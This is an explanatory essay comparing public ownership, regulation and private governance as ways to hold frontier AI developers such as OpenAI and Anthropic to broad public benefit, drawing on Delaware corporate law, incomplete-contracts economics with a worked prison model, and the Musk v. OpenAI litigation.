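# Public ownership, regulation or private governance: which best secures AI that benefits everyone?

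## What would AI that benefits everyone require, and who could secure it?

In June 2026 US President Donald Trump, the democratic socialist senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all spoke in favour of giving the American public a stake in AI companies, but they had different things in mind. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted half of each company, so that the public would have decision-making power, and that Altman told him he could not support that figure.

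Several frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models) say their purpose is to benefit humanity. The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 policy statement, gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Building such systems takes enormous sums, and the investors who supply them want a return. If returns to investors conflict with benefit to humanity, something has to hold the company to its public purpose. The state could own some or all of the company, or regulate it without owning it. The company could also bind itself through private governance, meaning rules and checks that come from a company or another private body rather than a legislature or regulator.

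### Four aims that can conflict

Almost nobody opposes AI that benefits everyone, partly because the phrase covers so much. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, met the same problem in companies' talk of "democratising" AI and found four meanings in it: letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, spreading the profits, and spreading influence over decisions about it. For judging how a company is owned and controlled, a slightly different division works better, because it gives safety a place of its own. Broad benefit then has four parts:

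- preventing harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model they never used;
- sharing the money, so that AI's profits reach people who own no AI shares;
- wide access, so that people can use the technology or get what it produces;
- preventing concentrated power, whether in a company, a government or a few individuals.

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promise on OpenAI's behalf a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth, widely shared gains, systems that stay safe and under human control, and power spread across society. But progress on one of these aims can set back another, most plainly in the case of safety. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that safety would be easy to achieve if it were the only goal, because we could simply not build AGI, but that this would mean giving up all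 the technology's potential benefits.

Access and safety can also conflict in particular products. Seger and colleagues describe an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using it, but anyone who wanted a chemical weapon could use it to search for new toxins. They suggest letting approved users run the tool and making the resulting medicines available to everyone, so that people can share the benefit without having access to the model. The choice of who gets access can be hard to reverse. Meta limited its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but someone leaked the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) about a week later.

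Sharing AI's profits is different from sharing power over it, though *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, puts "power centralization" and the unfair distribution of benefits in a single category of risk. A monopoly could pay half its profits to the public in equal cheques and still keep its power. If the state took voting shares instead, some of that power would pass to the government, which worries David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes his warning that nationalisation, the transfer of a private company or control of it to the state, would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Sharing profits can also conflict with making AI widely accessible, because citizens who live partly off an AI company's dividends have a reason to want its prices high.

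Seger and colleagues would put governance first. They argue that wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it and wider sharing of its profits are good only where the people affected would choose them, so a fair way of deciding matters more than any of the three. This is persuasive, but it leaves open who counts as "the people affected", and existing democratic institutions do not extend beyond national borders.

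"Humanity" is a much larger group than the citizens of any state. Trump spoke of a partnership with "the American public", and a fund that pays dividends to American households leaves out more than nine-tenths of the world. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), two philosophers at Google DeepMind, argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that this would not be enough, because everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from transformative technology. By "materially" they mean that a person actually receives goods, services or money, not just a theoretical opportunity. One of their five arguments is that where a person is born is luck, yet still strongly affects that person's prospects. Another is that AI draws on knowledge, data, minerals and labour from all over the world, so those who contributed, even indirectly, should get something back.

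Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that no single argument is enough to support their whole claim. The argument from human rights, for example, loses its force once people's basic needs are met. They do not deny that inventors may deserve more than others; they reject only an exclusive right to the gains. Some philosophers think duties across borders are weaker than duties among fellow citizens. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the present world economy fails even this lower standard, since one person in ten lives on less than about three dollars a day. Their claim is only about sharing AI's benefits. They treat the right to a say in how AI is governed and the control of its risks as separate matters, and they leave open which mechanism should be used.

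It is difficult to secure AI that benefits everyone through a single state, because governments answer to their own voters. A private arrangement can name a wider group of beneficiaries. Seger and colleagues describe one such proposal, the Windfall Clause. A company would promise to give away a meaningful part of its profits if they ever passed a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output, but the clause would bind only companies that chose to sign.

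### Who owns a company and who runs it

Ownership, charters and trusts all work through company law. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is mainly the law of Delaware, the US state where both are incorporated.

People who put money into a company receive shares, which normally give them a claim on any profit the company pays out and a vote at shareholders' meetings, chiefly to elect the directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. H2O's *Board of Directors*, a chapter from an open law casebook, explains that shareholders cannot manage the business from day to day. If they dislike a decision, they can vote for different directors or sell their shares.

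Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in another's interest and not one's own. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* divides it into a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. The duty of loyalty requires directors to pursue the company's good in good faith and forbids them to use their position for private gain. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and courts usually find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent. Under the "business judgment rule", a judge will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflicting interest and the board decides carefully and in good faith. So a shareholder that thinks a new model is too dangerous to release, whether a pension fund or the US Treasury, will seldom persuade a court to stop the release and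 has to persuade the board or replace it.

A company's charter, formally its certificate of incorporation, is the legal document that sets its purpose and share classes. The Delaware Code allows a purpose as broad as "any lawful act or activity", so a company that wants its mission to have legal weight has to write a narrower purpose. The OpenAI Charter is not a charter in this sense. Its statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" uses a legal term, but alone it gives no one standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court.

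Share classes can separate ownership of a company from control of it. Each share carries one vote by default, but under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* a company may issue classes with full, limited or no voting powers. Suppose a company has 900 ordinary shares with one vote each and 100 founders' shares with ten votes each. The founders own 10% of the shares but cast 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, about 53%. Some real arrangements go further. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, holds 26% of OpenAI's business and can appoint and remove all its directors, while a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose four of that company's seven. A state that held half of a company's shares but no votes would collect half the dividends and decide nothing. A state with a golden share, which gives its holder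 a veto over listed decisions whatever the share's economic value, could block a sale or a merger while earning almost nothing.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may charge for its services and own a business, but it has to spend what it earns on its stated purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its early filings, reviewed by Fortune (2026), described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It added a for-profit business in 2019, which the nonprofit still controls, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Because a charity has no owners to object if it strays from its purpose, the law leaves enforcement largely to a public official, the state attorney general. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, a commentary on a proposed restructuring of OpenAI, noted that the attorneys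 general of Delaware and California could sue the nonprofit to make it manage the business in line with its mission.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders, who can receive dividends and sell their shares at a gain. Unlike an ordinary company's directors, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter (Delaware Code, *Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation*, 2021). H2O's *Benefit Corporations* (2025) uses the example of Patagonia, a clothing company that sells backpacks at an estimated 50% margin and gives millions of dollars a year to environmental protection. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are PBCs.

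### Ownership, regulation and private governance

Under public ownership, a state shareholder, meaning a government or a fund it controls, can collect dividends to pass on and use its votes to help choose directors. Sanders wrote that his bill would share the financial gains and let the government block decisions that could harm Americans, Fortune (2026) reported. Supporters in the industry prefer much smaller holdings in a public wealth fund, which invests on the public's behalf and gives the returns to citizens or the public budget. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that the stakes under discussion were 1% to 5%, which is enough to pay a dividend but seldom enough to decide a vote.

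Regulation works through duties and penalties. A law can require every developer to test its models or report accidents, whoever owns the company, and a regulator or court can punish those that fail to comply. Company law also makes directors responsible for compliance. Delaware directors may not have the company break the law to make money, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that it has compliance policies and that managers follow them. The state can also raise money through taxes without owning shares. Regulation in this sense must be binding, which excludes Trump's executive order of June 2026. Lichtenberg points out that the order asks developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release but does not require it.

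Under private governance, a company binds itself. It can write a mission into its charter, publish commitments, or create a mission guardian, meaning a foundation, a trust or a set of directors with power to protect the mission against investors. These constraints vary a good deal in strength. Changing a charter takes a formal amendment, whereas management can often rewrite a safety policy it has published.

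Public ownership, regulation and private governance are often combined in practice. Sanders's bill would use a statute to create public ownership. A company could reach a similar result privately by donating shares to a public fund. At OpenAI, a public official backs up private governance. When the company restructured in 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that confirmed the foundation's power over the board and, as Stokel-Walker describes, authorised a safety committee inside the nonprofit to halt the release of a model.

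### Tests for comparing arrangements

Arguments about these routes often start badly because each side has a different part of broad benefit in mind. It helps to ask which of the four aims an arrangement serves, damages or doesn't affect. A non-voting public stake could share the financial gains without improving safety, and a licensing law could do the reverse.

AI that benefits everyone also requires a person or body that can make the company comply and would know when to act. A duty that nobody has standing to enforce depends on the company's goodwill. Even a guardian with clear powers is hard for outsiders to assess because, as the tax-law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, companies do not have to publish much about how they are governed.

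Legal authority can also fail under pressure. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Altman. Employees revolted, investors pushed for his return, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The episode is good evidence that formal authority over a company can give way within a week when staff and investors oppose it. It is weak evidence about how a board would fare in a safety crisis, because an independent review later traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to a dispute over safety. States also face pressure from elections, rivalry with other states, and budgets that come to rely on a company's dividends.

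The last consideration is who can undo the arrangement. A legislature can repeal a law. A government can sell its shares, or a later government can vote them differently. Charter amendments generally need the approval of the board and the shareholders, and the Delaware Code (2024) gives a share class its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. A guardian that holds such a class can therefore protect those rights indefinitely. But being hard to undo can also be a drawback, because rules written for the AI models of 2026 may fit later ones badly, and a trust or an agency that nobody can remove may drift from its purpose.

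## When does it matter who owns a company the state can regulate?

A safety law can bind a company whoever owns it. Economists argue that ownership matters for the decisions that no rule or contract covers. Whether the state should make those decisions depends on how much harm they can do and how much innovation the state would discourage by making them.

### If the state could write everything down

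David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Privatization, Information and Incentives* (1987), asked when a government could do better by producing something itself than by leaving production to a private firm. A government that does not know a firm's costs can still auction the right to produce and promise to pay the winner whatever the output is worth to society. The winner then earns most by choosing the output that is best for society after costs, and competition makes the bidders hand over their expected profit in advance. If the bidders are equally well informed and indifferent to risk, and the state can put its own valuation into an enforceable payment rule, the state gains nothing by running the firm itself. Sappington and Stiglitz called this the Fundamental Privatization Theorem, then examined how restrictive its conditions are.

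Hart (2003) argues more broadly, in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, that a government able to sign a contract covering every eventuality could achieve any goal, economic or otherwise, without owning the firm. Hidden information and hidden effort make it harder to get good behaviour out of a manager, but they do not by themselves make ownership necessary, because an owner and a regulator face the same difficulty and could offer the same incentives.

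A complete contract for AI would have to specify, in words a court could apply, what a developer must do about every ability a future model might have. Nobody could write such a contract, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

### What an owner gets to decide

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines owning an asset as holding the residual rights of control over it, which are all the rights that a contract does not list. In the paper's simplest example, a publisher hires a printer for a set number of copies and then finds that it could sell more. If the contract does not mention a second print run, whoever owns the press decides whether there will be one.

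Buying an asset therefore gives the buyer control over decisions the contract doesn't cover, but takes that control away from the previous owner. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant built beside a coal mine. Their contract does not mention ash, so years later the mine's owner is free to supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The plant's owner can pay the mine's owner to switch, or can avoid the problem by buying the mine at the start and ordering the coal the plant needs. But the mine's former owner, who now manages it as an employee, then needs permission to try a better way of working, and the new owner can demand a share of the gain. Because she expects this, she puts less effort into coming up with improvements. The new owner cannot solve the problem by promising to interfere only when it would be useful, because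 residual rights are by definition powers that nobody could specify in advance.

By this definition, some of what politicians call public ownership is hardly ownership. A 5% stake in an AI company would carry almost no residual control. A golden share confers only specific rights, so it is closer to regulation than to ownership. Sanders's proposal for a 50% voting stake in each company comes much closer to ownership.

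### A model of cost-cutting and innovation

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) applied the theory to a government that can run a prison with its own employees or pay a private company to run it. They note that the contract could equally be a regulatory policy, since rules also leave some things out.

One manager runs the prison and can put effort into cutting costs or into innovation. Cost-cutting effort, *e*, saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), in ways that do not break the contract. Innovation effort, *i*, raises quality by β(i), net of the cost of carrying out the improvement. The government and the manager can both see these effects, but neither could prove them to a court, so the contract cannot include rewards or penalties for them. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money.

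More effort is worthwhile until the last unit brings in exactly one unit of benefit. If c′ stands for the extra saving from a little more effort, and b′ and β′ for the extra harm and the extra improvement, society does best when

c′ − b′ = 1 and β′ = 1.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone. The owner keeps the whole saving while the public bears the whole loss of quality, so b′ drops out of the calculation. To be paid for an innovation, however, the owner has to strike a new bargain with the government, which is the only customer. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. The private owner therefore chooses effort so that

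c′ = 1 and β′/2 = 1.

A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change. Because they bargain over the net gain, harm to quality counts against a cost cut. But the government could also dismiss the manager, hire someone else and still put part of the idea into practice. The symbol λ stands for the share of the gain that it cannot get without the original manager. If λ is 1, the manager is irreplaceable and can bargain for half of the whole gain. If λ is 0.5, the manager can bargain only over half of the gain, and ends up with a quarter of it. In general the manager receives λ/2, so the conditions are

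(λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 and (λ/2)β′ = 1.

A low λ therefore means that public employees have weak incentives. A private owner cuts costs more and innovates less than is best for society, while a public manager does too little of both. The public manager never innovates more than the private owner, and innovates as much only when λ is 1.

It follows that private ownership is better when cost-cutting does little harm, or when there is little scope for cutting costs and public employees have weak incentives. Public ownership is better when the harm from cost-cutting nearly cancels the saving and either innovation matters little or public managers have almost as much reason to innovate as private ones. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower.

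### A worked example

Let λ = 0.5, c = 4√e and b = 3√e, so that every cost cut destroys quality worth three-quarters of what it saves. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm rises at least in proportion to effort, but 3√e rises more slowly than that. The conditions still give the best choices here because the net saving, c − b, grows more and more slowly as effort increases.

The private owner sets c′ = 2/√e equal to 1, which gives e = 4. This effort saves 8 and does harm worth 6, so after subtracting the effort of 4, society loses 2. The public manager gets only a quarter of a much smaller net gain, so he makes almost no effort to cut costs, and society ends up 0.11 better off.

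The rest depends on innovation. Suppose effort i produces an improvement worth β = 8√i. The private owner chooses i = 4 and produces an improvement worth 16, or 12 after subtracting effort. The public manager chooses i = 1 and produces 8, or 7 after subtracting effort. If innovation is half as productive, so that β = 4√i, the values after subtracting effort are 3 under the private owner and 1.75 under the public manager.

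| Value to society, after effort | Best possible | Private owner | Public manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting | 0.25 | −2 | 0.11 |
| Innovation, if β = 8√i | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| **Total, if β = 8√i** | **16.25** | **10** | **7.1** |
| Innovation, if β = 4√i | 4 | 3 | 1.75 |
| **Total, if β = 4√i** | **4.25** | **1** | **1.9** |

The ranking reverses because the damage from private cost-cutting stays the same while the advantage of private innovation shrinks. Public ownership is always about 2.1 better on cost-cutting. Private ownership is 5 better on innovation in the first case but only 1.25 better in the second. Public and private ownership tie when β is about 5.2√i.

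Changing λ can also reverse the ranking. With β = 8√i, public ownership does better than private ownership once λ passes about 0.76. This could matter for AI, where a few researchers may be very hard to replace. But λ works through pay, so a government would lose the benefit if it could not give its best researchers a large share of what their ideas were worth.

### Which harms can a rule cover?

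The prison evidence suggests how much a detailed rulebook can leave out. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards for adult institutions. Hart and colleagues found that most of them concerned process. For example, a prison had to have a written policy on a subject, but the standards usually did not specify what the policy should contain. Guards needed 120 hours of training in their first year, but the standards specified little about its quality. A company that ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey had a contract specifying the types of workers it should hire, yet it complied with those terms while employing guards whose previous job was guarding goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

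In Tennessee, state evaluators compared one private prison with two public ones and judged all three very high quality. But over fifteen months the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at the public ones. The evaluators gave this little weight because the prisons might have recorded injuries differently. Hart and colleagues admit that these are scraps of evidence and that nobody had compared quality systematically. The cases show that a contractor can cut quality without breaking its contract, but not how often contractors do so.

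AI rules can run into the same problem. A regulator can check whether a developer carried out a required test, reported an accident or protected its model's weights to a stated standard. It is much harder to write a rule about how thoroughly testers should look for dangers nobody has thought of, or how much doubt should delay a release. A company required to evaluate its models could comply with a shallow evaluation, much as a prison can meet a standard by having a manual. Ownership would matter for the decisions that are hard to write rules about.

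Better tests could change when ownership matters. Hart and colleagues favour private weapons manufacturers, even though shoddy weapons could be disastrous, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and test it before paying. If researchers found an equally reliable test of whether an AI model was safe, regulators could require models to pass it, and the argument for public ownership would weaken.

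Some AI harms look more like the harms of a private company controlling weapons than those of a company making them. Hart and colleagues imagine a company that owns a country's nuclear arsenal under contract and demands a huge payment in an emergency. A general could make the same demand, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. With the company, it would have to wait for a breach of contract, and by then it might be too late. If an AI system gave its owner similar power, the argument for public control would be strong even if public control considerably reduced innovation.

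Profits are only a rough guide to how much AI innovation is worth to society. A new medicine can be worth far more to patients than its developer earns, while a model that reaches the market a month before a similar one may earn its developer a great deal and add little for everyone else. Only the medicine has a large β, even though most people would call both innovations.

In the model, a government has no reason to own a company just for its profits, because the two sides can use the price in the original contract to divide the gains however they agree, whoever owns the prison. A government could use a tax or a licence fee in the same way for AI, as long as it can collect the money.

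### Where the assumptions fail

Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never does more harm than it saves, but they acknowledge that it could. With AI, a skipped test could easily save a few million dollars and let through a model that does billions in damage. Suppose the harm in the worked example were 6√e, one and a half times the saving. The government would then pay the private owner not to use the shortcut. Under the same equal split, the owner would profit from this bargain, and so would have a reason to look for harmful shortcuts in order to be paid to drop them. With β = 8√i, the total under private ownership would fall from 10 to 5.75, compared with 7 under public ownership. A government that can ban the shortcut by law would not have to pay the owner, but it would have to pass the ban in time.

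Regulation differs from an ordinary contract because a legislature can impose new terms, whereas a contractor has to agree to them. The state therefore has some residual control over companies it does not own. Ownership adds most to that control where decisions cannot wait for a new law, and little where a regulator already has broad emergency powers.

The model also contains only one prison and one customer, so firms don't compete. Competition would help if customers could judge quality for themselves, because a company that cut corners would have to charge less. Hart and colleagues conclude that in the ideal case, private suppliers would do exactly what is best for society. Customers can judge whether an AI system writes good code, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have been customers, so competition gives a developer little reason to protect them.

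A race between developers could make cost-cutting worse, because a developer that skips a month of testing saves the cost of the tests and may also take customers from a slower rival. Suppose this raised the private reward for cost-cutting in the worked example from 4√e to 6√e, with no extra benefit to society. The owner would increase cost-cutting effort from 4 to 9, and the total under private ownership would fall from 10 to 6, below the public total of 7.1. But that comparison assumes the public developer is not racing too, and a government that feared another country's AI programme would have its own reason to approve shortcuts.

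Public ownership works in the model partly because the government can see how a cost cut would affect quality. In *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered*, Schmitz traces two weaknesses in the theory to this assumption of equal information. The theory cannot explain why bargains fail after the contract is signed, and it makes ownership irrelevant whenever the parties can write incentive contracts. The assumption is particularly doubtful for AI, and the right to veto cost cuts is of little use to an official who cannot tell harmless cuts to safety testing from dangerous ones.

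There is also a theoretical objection to treating contracts as incomplete. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that the parties could agree in advance on a procedure of claims, challenges and fines that would give them a reason to tell the truth about things no court can verify. Such a procedure would remove much of the reason for ownership. Hart takes the objection seriously, but he knows of no contract that has used such a procedure and concludes that people are not rational enough for it to work. For a government choosing how to control an AI company, the lack of a working example matters more than the proof.

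Most of the analysis also assumes a benevolent government. When Hart and colleagues relax this assumption, the effect depends on the government's particular failing. A corrupt politician will privatise too much, because a future owner can expect half of the gains from the contract and will pay a bribe to get it. A future public prison governor has no job security and so will pay nothing. A politician who rewards supporters with jobs will keep too much in public ownership.

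Regulators can also fail to enforce their rules. The New Jersey company violated its contract on training, told its guards not to share information with government officials on the site, and encouraged the government to reassign an official who had complained. The immigration service did not do all it could to enforce the contract. If a company can capture its regulator, rules that look adequate will not prevent harm. Public ownership could remove the company's financial reason to resist regulation, but a state that profits from a company may regulate it less strictly.

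A government that nationalised a frontier AI developer would get its computers and model weights, but the researchers could leave. Hart points out that owning a coal mine would be worth little if its manager were indispensable, because she could demand a huge pay rise before obeying an order. OpenAI's directors faced a similar problem in 2023, when staff threatened to quit over Sam Altman's dismissal.

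### Shleifer's case for private ownership

Andrei Shleifer went further in *State versus Private Ownership* (1998), arguing that private ownership is generally better wherever the incentives to innovate and control costs need to be strong. He thought economists of the 1930s and 1940s had underestimated the dangers of socialism because they focused on prices and neglected how ownership encourages innovation. He argued that governments could meet many social goals by regulating private firms or contracting with them, and that competition, reputation and nonprofit providers would restrain those firms further. He also expected politicians to misuse state-owned firms often, because they pursue votes and money.

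That left a narrow case for state ownership. It applied only where there were large opportunities to cut quality in ways a contract cannot prevent, innovation was relatively unimportant, competition and consumer choice were weak, and firms faced little pressure to protect their reputations.

Frontier AI fits this list badly. Developers can probably cut safety in ways that no rule forbids, but innovation is important. Companies compete fiercely for customers, though this does little to protect anyone else. Reputation can discipline a company whose products fail often and visibly, but it protects much less against a rare disaster, because the company may profit for years before one happens and may not survive it. Shleifer's argument is therefore strong for ordinary AI products and much weaker for decisions that could cause a catastrophe. These decisions can be separated from product development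 to some extent, so a government could leave development in private hands and take control of a few dangerous decisions, such as whether to release a model with certain abilities.

Besley and Ghatak, in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, show that when contracts are incomplete, a public good should belong to whichever party values its benefits more, even if the other party makes the main investment. So if a government cares more about AI safety than shareholders do, it could be the right owner of an AI company even if the company's staff have all the ideas. Kusterer and Schmitz, in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, tested the argument in a laboratory with 480 participants. Their results supported the original property-rights theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore, but raised doubts about how robust Besley and Ghatak's version is.

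Besley and Ghatak's argument favours a nonprofit over the state if the nonprofit values the public good more, as it might. That would be a reason to give control to a mission guardian such as the OpenAI Foundation, especially where many of those who benefit live abroad. But Müller and Schmitz (2017), in *Optimal ownership of public goods in the presence of transaction costs*, found that government ownership can be better even when the nonprofit cares more, if it is costly for the two sides even to start negotiating. Nonprofit status also does not fully restrain cost-cutting because, as Hart notes, a nonprofit can still spend what it saves on higher salaries.

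## What does a mission in a company's charter oblige it to do?

A mission in a for-profit company's charter obliges the directors to consider it. It seldom requires a particular decision, and few people can sue the directors if they ignore it. A charity's mission is more binding because the law requires the charity to use its money and property for that mission. A published policy statement, such as the OpenAI Charter, is hardly binding at all.

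### Three interests and no fixed weights

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, almost any good effect on people other than the shareholders qualifies, whether artistic, economic, medical, religious or scientific, and so does reducing a bad effect. Anthropic (2026) gives its mission as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A purpose this broad gives a judge little basis for deciding whether a company decision serves it.

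Section 365 of the Code requires directors to balance this benefit against the interests of shareholders and of people the company affects, but it does not rank the three or give a formula for balancing them. It also protects directors' judgement by treating their fiduciary duties as met if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

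Suppose a PBC's safety team asks for two more months to test a model while a rival prepares to release a similar one. The directors read the team's report, hear what a delay would cost, and release the model at once. A court would ask only whether any sensible person could have approved the release, so the directors would probably win even though many sensible people would have waited. They would probably also win if they had waited and lost a billion dollars in sales. They would lose only if they had decided without the relevant information, had a personal conflict of interest, or done something indefensible.

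A director does not have a conflict of interest merely because an early release would sharply raise the value of their shares, unless the same holding would create a conflict in an ordinary company.

A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years. The report must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board chose to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of how well the company has done. Delaware does not require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it, although a company can require both in its charter or bylaws. Nevada is stricter. When Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became a benefit corporation there, The Decoder reported that state law required an outside assessment every year and a public report.

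### Who can sue, and what they could win

Only a PBC's shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of its shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, a holding worth $2 million is also enough, which is a lower threshold than 2% for any company worth more than $100 million. H2O notes that Delaware sets no minimum holding for shareholders who sue on an ordinary company's behalf.

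Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that OpenAI, then still private, raised money at a valuation of $852 billion. At that valuation, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion. Nvidia and SoftBank each invested $30 billion, enough for roughly 3.5%. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that was conditional, and the other $15 billion alone would not have met the 2% threshold. The possible plaintiffs are therefore the OpenAI Foundation, a few very large investors, and any group of smaller investors that could pool $17 billion of shares.

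Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 at $83 each. A plaintiff needs $2 million of shares to sue, or about 24,100 shares at that price. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, so the plaintiff could own as little as one part in 750,000 of it. A small pension fund, a group of employees or a public wealth fund could sue. If OpenAI listed, its threshold would fall that day from billions of dollars to $2 million.

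The public has no standing to enforce the duty. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is meant to benefit humanity, but people who own no shares in it cannot sue over the balance its directors strike. If criminals used a PBC's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might be able to sue the company for negligence, as it might with any company, but it could not sue the board for neglecting its mission.

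A shareholder who won might not receive any money, because plaintiffs usually bring this kind of case as a derivative suit, on behalf of the company, and any damages go to the company. There may be no damages at all, because Delaware lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying them for careless decisions, though not for disloyal or bad-faith ones. Where the directors have no conflict of interest, failing to balance the three interests counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. If the charter exempts directors from damages for that failure, the most a plaintiff can realistically hope for is a court order, perhaps one that halts a merger or makes the board reconsider a decision. An order to stop a company from publishing a model's weights could be valuable, but it would have to come before publication, because a court cannot recall the weights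 once thousands of people have copies.

Shareholders could also use the balancing duty against the mission. Their financial interests are one of the three interests that directors must weigh, so an investor with enough shares could sue, arguing that the board had given up too much profit for safety. The protection for directors' judgement would defeat most of these suits too.

### How the law protects a charity's purpose

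A charity's board, unlike that of a public benefit corporation (PBC), cannot decide to use the organisation's assets for private profit. Delaware also bars nonprofits from merging with PBCs, so a charity cannot become a business that way.

FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of a January 2026 ruling by federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, explains how California enforces charitable trusts. To create one, a person must show an intention to do so, provide property, and have a charitable purpose. A gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust, but a gift for its general purposes does not.

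Until 1964 only California's attorney general could sue to enforce such a trust. The state's supreme court then allowed suits by trustees and others with a "special interest", partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. Later courts extended the right to sue to some donors. In a 2005 case, a foundation had paid for a professorship of heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on condition that the money would go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the foundation's terms. UCLA failed to appoint a qualified surgeon, and a court let the foundation sue.

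Members of the public cannot sue a charity just because it is supposed to benefit them, so enforcement depends heavily on the attorney general. Fortune (2025) reported that former OpenAI employees and several charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025 to block the company's planned restructuring. The two officials later negotiated conditions for a revised plan. California's attorney general also declined to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. An attorney general can demand changes that no private plaintiff could obtain, but can also decide that a case is too weak, too expensive or too unpopular to bring.

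A charity can keep its purpose while most of its work moves to a for-profit business. After OpenAI created such a business in 2019, it transferred all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property there. Investors' profits were capped at a total "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after investors had reached that cap. The nonprofit still controlled the business, and OpenAI argued that it needed investors' money to pursue its mission. Musk argued that OpenAI had turned a charity into a source of private wealth.

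### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, including rent payments that continued until September 2020. He said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in federal court. His claims included breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit that someone else provided. He also accused Microsoft, which had committed about $13.75 billion to OpenAI's business, of helping them.

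Some of the evidence was embarrassing for OpenAI. In November 2017, while Brockman and Altman were assuring Musk that they supported the nonprofit structure, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He added that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. But Musk had himself proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, to pay for its research.

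Musk first had to show that he had a right to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit. OpenAI argued that Musk had given most of the money through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose sponsor legally owns what donors put in. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January 2026 that he could sue anyway. She reasoned that he had a special interest as the creator of the alleged trust, and that excluding gifts made through intermediaries would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. She left the question of whether he had attached the conditions to be decided at trial.

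The trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI did not settle what the company's mission obliges it to do. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. The Free Press Journal reported that the time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment.

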